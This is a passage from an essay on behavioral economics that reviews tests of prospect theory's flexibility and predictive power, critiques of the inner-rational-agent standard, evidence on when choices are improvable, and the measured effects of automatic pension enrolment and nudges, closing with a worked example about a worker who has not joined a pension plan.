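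Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, repeated the exercise but generated the artificial data differently and added the conversion back into money that the earlier formula lacked. The full theory now scored only 0.123. Fixing the height of the weights raised the score to 0.584, with almost no loss of completeness.

Arithmetic explains much of this jump. The weight on the larger prize is

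*w(p) = δp<sup>γ</sup> / (δp<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>)*

where *δ* sets the height. At a probability of one half, *p<sup>γ</sup>* and *(1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>* are equal, and the weight is *δ/(δ + 1)* whatever *γ* is. With a straight value function, an even chance of $100 is then worth $20 if *δ* is 0.25 and $80 if *δ* is 4. If *δ* is fixed at 1, the weight is exactly one half. The study didn't allow the value function to be convex for gains, so the even chance can't be worth more than $50. The simpler version therefore rules out everybody who would pay more than the average payoff for an even-chance gamble. Few real people would do that, so the restriction costs little accuracy, but many of the invented people would.

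The 2020 study found that fixing the same parameter lowered completeness by 11 points, so how much the parameter contributes depends on details such as the conversion. The restrictiveness score also depends on how researchers invent the data. Small changes to the method in 2020 produced scores from 0.17 to 0.41 for the full theory. The scores are more useful for comparing models tested on the same invented data than as absolute numbers.

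Fudenberg, Gao and You compared prospect theory with prediction software. An algorithm pretrained on artificial tables of data scored 0.014, meaning that it could learn nearly any pattern. A language model scored 0.025 when it could write and run its own code, and 0.328 when it had to write its prediction program in one go, because it then relied mostly on formulas from the prospect-theory family. All of these predicted real people about as well as the two-parameter version of prospect theory, although that version rules out far more patterns. The language model may have seen the Zurich data in training, since they are public. Two other automated methods were more flexible than prospect theory but predicted real people worse, with completeness of 92 and 74 percent.

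### Prospect theory with its usual numbers

These tests fit a theory's parameters to some of the data. But an economist predicting how a new group will behave often has to take the parameters from earlier studies. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) tested theories without fitting them. She drew parameter values at random from the range considered plausible in the literature and used them to predict the Zurich valuations.

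Prospect theory kept 66 percent of its completeness. Expected utility kept 85 percent, but its completeness was lower to begin with because it fits these valuations poorly even at its best. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what they think a gamble is worth, kept 3 percent, so nearly all of its apparent success came from fitting.

The models also look less flexible when their parameters are held to the usual values. Einsiedler found that the formulas alone rule out little conceivable behavior, but that the parameter values in the literature rule out most of what the formulas allow. With its usual values, prospect theory is about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete. The complaint that prospect theory could fit anything therefore applies much less to economists who fix its parameters in advance than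 to those who estimate them afresh for each data set.

When one model fits better and another rules out more, completeness and restrictiveness don't settle which to prefer. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva 2026) combines the two by measuring how briefly the data can be described with each model. A better fit shortens the description, but a model is penalized more the wider the range of data it could have fitted. Cueva generated artificial answers from expected utility and tested whether several methods could distinguish it from a rival theory that weights probabilities. Both theories had two parameters. Two standard methods that penalize models by counting parameters picked expected utility only 48 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, because the rival was so flexible that it often fitted the noisy answers better than expected utility did. The compression method was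 right 99 percent of the time. On the Zurich data, it favored simple probability-weighting models over fuller versions of prospect theory.

### Applying a model to new gambles

Economists usually want a model for situations where they have no data yet. A model estimated on one group's choices between insurance plans is useful if it predicts another group's choices between different plans. Liang calls this portability.

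Andrews and colleagues tested how well expected utility and prospect theory predict people's valuations of gambles, using data from 44 groups of subjects in 14 papers. They compared the theories with two flexible algorithms, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. When they trained and tested each method on the same group, both algorithms predicted valuations slightly more accurately than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups.

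The researchers then trained each method on one group, used it to predict another, and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods reached when fitted directly to the new group. In the middle 90 percent of cases, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest did as well as prospect theory at its best, but its bad predictions were much worse.

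The random forest did badly because it was applied to new gambles, not because it had learned quirks of the people it was trained on. Andrews and colleagues tested this with a study that had given nearly the same 27 gambles to people in 30 countries. Although the people differed from country to country, the random forest's disadvantage almost disappeared.

Suppose that in all the training data, people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree learns to predict $3, while expected utility learns how curved the utility function is. For a gamble that pays $20 with a 10 percent chance and $10 otherwise, expected utility predicts a value a little under $11, but the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the worst possible outcome. In the real data, the random forest's error was about five and a half times prospect theory's when the training gambles all had the same pair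 of prizes, and about 1.4 times when they did not. The difference was also smaller after training on three groups instead of one.

This is good evidence that economic theories capture something general about how people value gambles, and that ordinary tests of accuracy don't detect it. It doesn't show that the theories carry over to other kinds of decision, because every group in the study valued gambles with two outcomes and stated odds.

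### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Fifty gambles are a small sample of the choices people could face. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published an experiment with nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, in which people chose between the two instead of stating a price. They trained neural networks constrained only by the structure of a theory. One had to follow expected utility but could learn any utility function. Another could also learn any way of weighting probabilities.

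The version with probability weights predicted only slightly better than the version without them, a far smaller gap than the one between 95 and 11 percent. One reason is that the "expected utility" network already included part of prospect theory, which introduced the idea of giving gains and losses different curves. Another may be that people here chose between gambles instead of filling in price lists, where careless answers can add to the apparent weighting.

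Models that let a gamble's value depend on the gamble it was paired with were even more accurate. Expected utility and prospect theory rule this out because they value each gamble separately and then compare the two values. The priority heuristic is one rule that does compare gambles directly, but this result doesn't show that people use it.

In Liang's survey, economic models predict almost as well as flexible algorithms when people value gambles with two or three outcomes and when they decide whether to cooperate in a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. The models do much worse than the algorithms when the odds are unknown, when people play an unfamiliar game, and when people choose between two gambles in problems like Peterson's. Nobody has found a general rule for when economic models will predict nearly as well as the algorithms.

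Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan built an algorithm that searches for gambles on which people violate expected utility theory. It rediscovered the Allais paradox and found patterns that nobody had described before. Human subjects then violated the theory on gambles that followed the new patterns.

### Two hundred biases or one wrong model

The economist Jason Collins thinks that collecting such patterns has gone on too long. His essay *We don't have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (Works in Progress, 2022) compares behavioral economics with astronomy before Copernicus. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept finding movements that didn't fit, so they added smaller circles, called epicycles, and then more adjustments. Collins argues that the more than 200 entries in Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases are deviations from the wrong model.

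Collins's main objection is that a long enough list of biases can explain any behavior. An adviser who wants to know why someone saves too little can choose among loss aversion, present bias, overconfidence and many others. Because some of these push in opposite directions, one of them will fit whatever the saver does. Collins cites a trial of 53 programmes to increase gym visits, in which the forecasts of health experts, behavioral practitioners and laypeople had no relation to which programmes worked. In a similar trial on vaccination, laypeople predicted the results but behavioral scientists did not.

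Thaler doesn't expect a single theory to replace the rational-agent model. In a passage Collins quotes in *A unified behavioural theory of economic activity*, Thaler predicts that behavioral economics will have "a multitude of theories and variations on those theories", as psychology does. He adds that engineers build bridges that stay up without a general theory of structural engineering. Collins thinks this is too pessimistic, and replies that few theories of bridge building could ignore physics. Thaler has some of the same worry, too. According to *Misbehaving at the LSE*, a report of a talk he gave in London, he doesn't want economics to end up with a separate theory for each behavior in each context.

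According to Collins, a better model would judge decisions by their total error and not by bias alone, allow for the mind's limited computing power, and examine a rule together with the environment in which people use it. Gigerenzer, Simon and the resource-rational theorists have worked on all three. Collins also wants economists to draw on evolutionary biology and computer science. He cites Sarah Brosnan's experiments, in which chimpanzees were reluctant to swap one food for another but not to swap toys. They held on to tools only when they could use them to reach food. If the endowment effect evolved to protect animals in risky exchanges of things that mattered to them, a theory could predict where it will appear instead of just adding it to a list of biases.

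Restrictiveness quantifies Collins's complaint, and the results for prospect theory are mixed. With free parameters, the theory fits much of the data a computer can make up. With its usual parameters, it makes fairly definite predictions, most of them correct. This supports Thaler's view, since a partial theory can predict choices in new gambles better than an algorithm with no economics built in. But economists have run these tests almost entirely on gambles and simple games. A list of 200 biases can't be scored for completeness, because it doesn't specify when each bias applies.

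Collins doesn't offer a model that anyone could score either, so Thaler accurately describes the present state of knowledge, but his description is weaker as a forecast. Copernicus's system, published in 1543, still used epicycles and predicted the planets' positions about as well as the older Earth-centered system. Prediction improved greatly only after Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, more than sixty years later.

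## Using the models to advise people and design policy

An economist can predict how people value a gamble without knowing whether they value it well. Someone who advises a saver or designs a pension plan also has to judge whether people are valuing their options well.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, write the problem as

*ε = D − D\**

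where *D* is what a person chooses, such as the share of her pay she saves, and *D\** is what she would choose if she understood her situation and had thought it through. An economist who takes choices as proof of what people want assumes that *ε* is zero. On that view, a worker who saves nothing wants to save nothing. An official who nudges people changes the way a form or a shelf presents their options, but leaves the options and their prices alone. That official assumes that *ε* has the same sign for nearly everybody.

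Each assumption is wrong about many people. In a survey of Americans aged 60 to 79, more than half wished they had saved more when they were younger. But a worker who is about to lose her home, or who is skipping a medical procedure she can't afford, may need to save less.

### The inner rational agent

Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Their example is a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to choose the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves".

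Anyone designing a policy to steer people away from errors has to know which choices those people would judge to be errors. Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A person with all of these is very close to the rational agent. *Process rationality and human wellbeing* discusses a criticism by Mario Rizzo, who complains that behavioral economists who favor such policies reject rationality as a description of people but keep it as the standard for how they ought to behave.

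In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this standard assumes a strange picture of a human being, as a rational agent with consistent preferences trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, the adviser's job is to find out what the inner agent wants.

They test the picture on a customer called Joe, who chooses whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front. Suppose Joe acquires perfect attention, knowledge, reasoning and self-control. He would know exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he could not work out from this how much health a slice of cake is worth. If his reasons don't settle the question, he may still choose whichever dish is at the front, without making any error that the director could correct.

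The coffee mugs raise the same difficulty. Sellers asked $7.12 for a mug that choosers valued at $3.12, and the difference is hard to justify. But an adviser who calls the pattern irrational still doesn't know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had workers pick a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks. The time of day when they chose shouldn't matter, but it isn't obvious whether people's hungry choices or their full ones reflect what they really want.

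Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a household that pays more than it has to has made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less. Their criticism applies to choices where there is no agreed ranking of the options, which include much of what behavioral economists study.

### Replies from behavioral welfare economics

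Behavioral welfare economists try to measure how well off people are when their choices conflict. Several of them, and several philosophers, have argued that they can do this without assuming that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside each person. Hausman (2025), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, drops that assumption and still defends some paternalistic nudges. *The Econ within or the Econ above* separates two senses of rationality, one about how a person reasons and the other about whether her preferences fit together. An adviser who uses the second sense needs a standard of coherence for judging the person's preferences, but doesn't have to assume an inner reasoner.

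This is a fair answer to the criticism that the psychology is bad. It helps the director less, because Joe's preferences would be equally coherent whether he always took the cake or always took the fruit.

The economist Douglas Bernheim avoids the problem in another way. In the approach he developed with Antonio Rangel and restated in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, an adviser treats all of a person's choices as evidence about her welfare except those he has a specific reason to discard. If the remaining choices conflict, he ranks two options only where they agree. Suppose a student would want $7.12 to give up a mug but would choose $3.12 over receiving one. The adviser can conclude that she is better off with the mug than with $3, and better off with $8 than with the mug. For amounts between $3.12 and $7.12, her choices conflict, so he can't rank the mug against the money. Thoma (2020)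 argues that this framework withstands the inner-agent criticism because it makes no claim about the student's underlying preferences.

An adviser this modest often has nothing to recommend. The advice also depends on the reasons for discarding a choice. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, summarizes the critics' worry that outsiders see mistakes where there are none. For example, people may eat brownies because they really like them, not because of present bias. Advisers therefore need a test that separates errors from tastes.

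### Three tests for improvable choices

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three such tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information and goals as the person, but perfect powers of calculation, would have chosen differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake, because a person may be acting sensibly when she uses a shortcut to save effort, even if the planner could choose better for her.

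In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online chose between bags of colored tickets. One choice was between $25 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $30. A second version multiplied both probabilities by 0.2, making the choice one between a 20 percent chance of $25 and a 16 percent chance of $30. Under the independence axiom, a person who takes the sure $25 in the first version should also take the 20 percent chance of $25 in the second. Many people instead switch to the 16 percent chance of $30. Economists call this switch the common ratio effect, and it is closely related to Allais's paradox.

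The gamble in the first version pays $24 on average. Subjects chose between a sure sum and a gamble. The sure sum was a dollar more than the gamble's average payoff in half of the tasks and a dollar less in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would take the sure sum 50 percent of the time. Subjects took it about 75 percent of the time. The question is whether this caution is an error.

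One way to test whether a choice is an error is to check whether the person understood the options. Subjects filled in a table with the probability and payment for each color of ticket, and an adviser using this test discards any choice for which the table is wrong. Subjects got 11 percent of the tables for gambles wrong. They took the sure sum 75 percent of the time when their tables were correct and 67 percent when they were incorrect, so by this test caution is not an error.

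In a second test, the adviser discards the choices that subjects felt unsure about. Subjects rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. When confidence was 50 or higher, they took the sure sum 78 percent of the time. Below 50, they took it only 43 percent of the time and the common ratio effect reversed, so by this test the incautious choices are the errors.

Oprea used the third test, pattern matching, with his riskless mirrors. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which subjects had to calculate, so one option was always worth more. They still took the "safe" option 64 percent of the time, when 50 percent was correct. They also showed a common ratio effect of 14 percentage points, against 17 for real gambles, so this test classifies caution as an error.

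| Test | Choices the adviser discards | Verdict on caution |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Those with a wrong table | Not an error |
| Confidence | Those the person felt unsure about | Its absence is the error |
| Pattern matching | Those in a pattern that also appears without risk | An error |

### Why the tests disagree

The riskless tasks have right answers, so Bernheim and colleagues could use them to check the first test. It missed about a quarter of the wrong choices, because some people filled in the table correctly and then picked the smaller sum. They may have doubted their arithmetic and preferred the option that didn't require any. An adviser who finds a misunderstanding therefore has good evidence against a choice, but finding none doesn't show that the choice is sound.

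To check the confidence test, the researchers asked 600 new subjects why they had felt less than fully confident. Each subject rated eight possible reasons. Only four of them, such as having used an unreliable shortcut, imply that the person thinks she could have chosen better. For choices between gambles, one of these four was the top-rated reason 22 percent of the time, and one of the other four was the top-rated reason 87 percent of the time. (These add up to more than 100 because of ties.) Half the time, the top reason was that the option they had chosen might turn out badly. Knowing that she may lose a gamble is enough to lower a person's confidence rating.

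This is a serious objection to using confidence ratings for gambles. It applies less directly to the finding of Enke and colleagues that impatience declines less with delay when people are sure of their choices, because a promised payment in 12 months isn't a lottery. Still, some people in that study may have felt unsure because they valued the two options almost equally, and Bernheim and colleagues did not test choices over time.

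Pattern matching failed for a simpler reason. Many subjects thought the riskless tasks involved risk. In one version of the experiment, subjects filled in the tables just before choosing, so the researchers could see who had made this mistake. Those who had made it chose the "safe" option 71 percent of the time, while the rest chose it 53 percent of the time, close to the correct 50.

Bernheim and colleagues also ran an experiment on 1,200 people using Oprea's layout, which differed from their own. Subjects who answered every comprehension question correctly took the sure sum in 81 percent of the real gambles and 49 percent of the riskless tasks. If inattention or a shared shortcut produced the caution, these attentive subjects should have been less cautious about real gambles, but they were slightly more cautious. This is the best evidence so far against Oprea's general claim, at least for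 choices between two options. It doesn't show that caution over small sums is wise, and Rabin's argument still applies to anyone who wants to justify that caution by the expected utility of wealth.

An adviser can check that the woman who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 knows the odds and the sums. If she does, he has no reliable evidence that she is making an error, though she may be. Bernheim and colleagues think that wrongly overruling a good choice is worse than missing a bad one, which is a reason to leave her alone. An adviser who simply applied the rational-agent model would tell her to take the bet.

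### What automatic enrolment does to saving

Retirement saving looks like an easier case for the behavioral adviser, because many people say they are making a mistake. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes a survey in which 68 percent of employees said they were saving too little, and 3 percent went on to save more.

Many American employers offer a 401(k), an account to which an employee contributes part of her salary and the employer often adds a match. In the traditional plan, she fills in a form to join. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that had switched to enrolling new employees at 3 percent of pay unless they opted out. Participation among recent hires rose from 49 to 86 percent, although the options and the match had not changed. Most stayed at 3 percent, including some who would probably have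 chosen a higher rate.

Few results in economics have influenced policy as much as the finding that people tend to stick with defaults. American law now requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol employees automatically, and Britain has a similar national requirement. The effect is also large outside rich countries. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, found that automatic enrolment in a savings account raised participation among employees in Afghanistan by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% employer match would have.

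However, participating in a savings plan is not the same as building wealth, and early studies mostly followed people for about a year at one employer. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed employees for up to five years and measured what remained in their accounts when they left. They studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both, and compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the same final balance, after withdrawals and lost matching contributions.

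The early studies' method, which uses first-year savings and assumes that 85 percent of people accept the automatic increases, gives an average rise in saving of 2.6 percent of income across the nine firms. Counting everything gives a rise of 0.6 percent, which for someone earning $40,000 is $240 a year instead of $1,040. Automatic enrolment by itself added 0.6 percent of income, automatic increases added 0.2 percent where enrolment was already automatic, and the two introduced together added 0.8 percent.

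The effect of automatic enrolment shrank for several reasons. People who had to join on their own often did so later, and they raised their contribution rates faster than those who were enrolled automatically. Only 40 percent of employees accepted the first automatic increase. Many left before they had worked long enough to keep the employer's match, and people who left withdrew 42 percent of the money in cash. Automatic enrolment also creates many small accounts, which people are especially likely to cash out, and employers may close accounts under $1,000 without asking.

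Nine firms are a small sample, and employees elsewhere accept automatic increases more often. When the researchers adjusted for the higher acceptance rate, the effect of introducing both policies together rose only to 1.1 percent. Their method also assumes that people behave the same way in every later job, under the same kind of plan.

Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, reached a similar conclusion from over 100 American plans and a British survey. Automatic enrolment made saving less unequal, but the gain in saving after 12 months had become modest by 36 months. He explains the pattern with a model in which people plan over their whole lives and face a cost of about $250 for changing their savings rate. Earlier economists had needed a cost of thousands of dollars to explain why workers passed up free money. The workers in his model accept a low rate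 for now because they can make up for it later. If he is right, a version of the rational-agent model explains the most famous success of behavioral economics fairly well. Choukhmane calculates that in this case automatic enrolment improves welfare only if the policymaker is paternalistic or cares strongly about redistribution.

A badly chosen default does more harm than no default. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* describes a plan in which the employer matched only contributions above 12 percent, which made 12 percent a poor choice for almost anybody. Employees who stayed at that rate earned about a third less than the usual relationship between pay and savings rates would predict. An economist who assumed that their behavior reflected their preferences would conclude that low-paid workers especially want to save without a match.

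### How much nudges achieve in general

Most nudges, such as letters, reminders and redesigned forms, are weaker than defaults. Governments have set up units to test them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares all 126 trials run by two of the largest such units in the United States, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points, or 8 percent of the starting level, in the units' trials.

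Selective publication accounts for about 70 percent of the gap. If journals prefer striking results, a small trial is published mainly when chance has inflated its measured effect. DellaVigna and Linos had all of the units' trials, so those results were not filtered this way. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the kinds of nudge, since academics more often approach people in person and governments tend to write letters.

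An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worthwhile, because a reminder that costs a few cents per person and goes to a million people would get 14,000 more of them to act.

In the same year, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined a much broader collection of more than 200 published studies of nudges, including defaults, and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. A few months later, Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in the same journal that this figure mostly reflected publication bias. Small studies had found larger effects than big ones, as they would if journals had rejected small studies that found no effect. After a statistical correction, Maier and colleagues estimated an average of 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. They allowed that some nudges might work even if the average effect was close to zero.

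The corrected effect of 0.04 standard deviations fits the government trials surprisingly well. About 17.5 percent of people in those trials acted without a nudge, which gives a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points. An effect of 0.43 would therefore mean 16 more people in every hundred acting, and an effect of 0.04 would mean 1.5 more. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) looks for the causes of the smaller effect in how motivated people already were and in substitution, where the nudged action replaces another that people would have taken anyway.

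Experts can learn to predict the average effect of nudges. DellaVigna and Linos found that most forecasters overestimated what the units' nudges would achieve, but people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right. Predicting which nudge will work is much harder. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a megastudy, a single experiment that compares many treatments on the same population and outcome. Teams of scientists designed 53 four-week programmes to get about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. About 45 percent of the programmes measurably raised weekly visits, by 9 to 27 percent, but only 8 percent had an effect that the researchers could still detect after the programmes ended. The experts' forecasts had no relation to the results.

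The best programme gave members a reward worth a few cents for coming back after a missed workout. It would probably achieve less than the full 27 percent elsewhere, because the best of 53 noisy results probably reflects luck as well as a real effect, just as the winning bidder in an auction has probably overestimated the prize.

### Individual errors and the rules around them

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had both worked on nudges, argued in 2022 that behavioral scientists had been solving the wrong problem. They distinguish an "i-frame", which traces social problems to the weaknesses of individuals, from an "s-frame", which traces them to the system of rules, taxes and prices. Obesity rose in rich countries over the last fifty years although people there did not lose their self-control, so a change in the food supply is a likelier cause than a change in willpower. They point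 out that companies that benefit from the existing rules favor the i-frame. BP, for example, popularized the idea that each person should calculate a carbon footprint. *An s-frame agenda for behavioral public policy research* (Connolly, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) returns to the argument.

The worry about distraction has some experimental support. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge towards green energy. But the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, so reporting small effects honestly may be enough to prevent the distraction.

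A common reply is that defaults and financial incentives work together. Britain's pension reform, for example, enrolled workers by default and required employers to contribute. As the minimum contribution rose from 2 to 5 to 8 percent of pay, people did not opt out in larger numbers, partly because opting out meant giving up more money from their employer.

Rules can also work better than prices. In a 2014 study of Danish savers, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that a dollar of tax subsidy for pensions raised total saving by about one cent, because most people ignored the incentive and the rest moved money they had already saved. When employers had to pay into pensions, only about 30 percent of the increase was offset by lower saving elsewhere and more debt. This supports Chater and Loewenstein on the power of rules, but it also shows why rule-makers need to know how people behave. An economist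 relying on the rational-agent model would have expected the subsidy to raise saving more than it did and the required contributions to raise it less.

### A worker who hasn't joined the pension plan

Suppose a company with a traditional plan asks two advisers what to do about a new employee who earns $40,000 and hasn't signed up. If she paid in 6 percent of her salary, $2,400 a year, the company would add $1,200, which she would keep only if she stayed three years. She also has credit card debt at 20 percent interest, and the pension fund earns 5 percent.

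These figures ignore taxes and assume that each year's money is paid in at the start of the year. If the employee joins the plan instead of paying down her credit card, after three years her extra debt exceeds her own savings in the fund by about $2,500, but the company's match has grown to about $4,000. She is therefore about $1,500 better off for having joined if she stays the three years. If she leaves just before then, she loses the match and is about $2,500 worse off. In Vanguard's plans with automatic features, 52 percent of new employees leave their jobs within three years.

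An adviser who uses the rational-agent model sees no mistake here, because the worker probably knows better than the company how long she will stay. He would advise the company to leave the plan alone or, if it wants her to save more, to let her keep the match sooner.

The behavioral adviser suspects that the employee means to join the savings plan but keeps putting off the paperwork because of present bias. The adviser would enrol her automatically, raise her contribution rate each year, and make the money hard to withdraw when she changes jobs. Choi and colleagues suggest something like the last step because so much of the money leaves the plan at that point.

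*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) compares several explanations for why people stay at the default, and shows that the best default also depends on the explanation. If changing the contribution rate is a nuisance, the company should pick the rate that the fewest people will want to change. If people procrastinate, it may do better with a default that nobody likes, or with no default at all, because either makes them decide.

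The company could find out which adviser is wrong by making a random group of new employees tick yes or no to joining the plan. The form would take as long as before, but nobody could put it off. If people had stayed out because they didn't want to join, about as many would tick no as had stayed out before. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied a company that had required this choice and found that enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to opt in, which is evidence against the rational-agent explanation for a large minority of workers.

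A second random group could see the two sums before ticking the box. Ludwig and colleagues propose this kind of check because people who have already reached a considered judgment should rarely change their minds when given more information. If workers with card debt and plans to move on still decline, the company should stop treating them as a problem. If many change their answer, they had misunderstood the plan rather than lacked patience or willpower. Some may think that leaving early would lose them their own contributions as well as the match. Neither adviser had asked whether they believed this. In Germany, where low-paid workers join the public pension automatically, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found in *Opt-in or Opt-out?* that the default had more effect on people who didn't know whether they were enrolled.

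Advising people individually would avoid having to choose one policy for everybody. In an early trial of Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's "Save More Tomorrow" plan, 286 of 315 employees agreed to meet a financial consultant. Of those 286, 28 percent agreed to save more immediately, 56 percent committed to saving more from their next pay rise, and 16 percent did neither. Ludwig and colleagues think that software, including language models, could give such advice cheaply and take account of a person's debts and plans. They admit that researchers still need a better way to measure whether the advice brings people closer to their considered judgment.

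After three years the company should look at the employees' debts as well as their pension balances. Estimates that Choi and colleagues cite suggest that extra credit-card and similar borrowing cancels about 20 percent of the saving that automatic enrolment creates. The company should also be careful about what it infers from withdrawals. The rational-agent adviser will take a cashed-out account as proof that the worker never wanted to save, while the behavioral adviser will see the same present bias that kept her from joining. The company could ask employees a year ahead what they would do with the money if they left, then compare their answers with what they do. Someone who lost her job and needed the cash may have changed her mind for good reasons. Someone who planned to leave the money alone, moved straight to a better-paid job and withdrew it anyway fits the behavioral adviser's explanation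 better.
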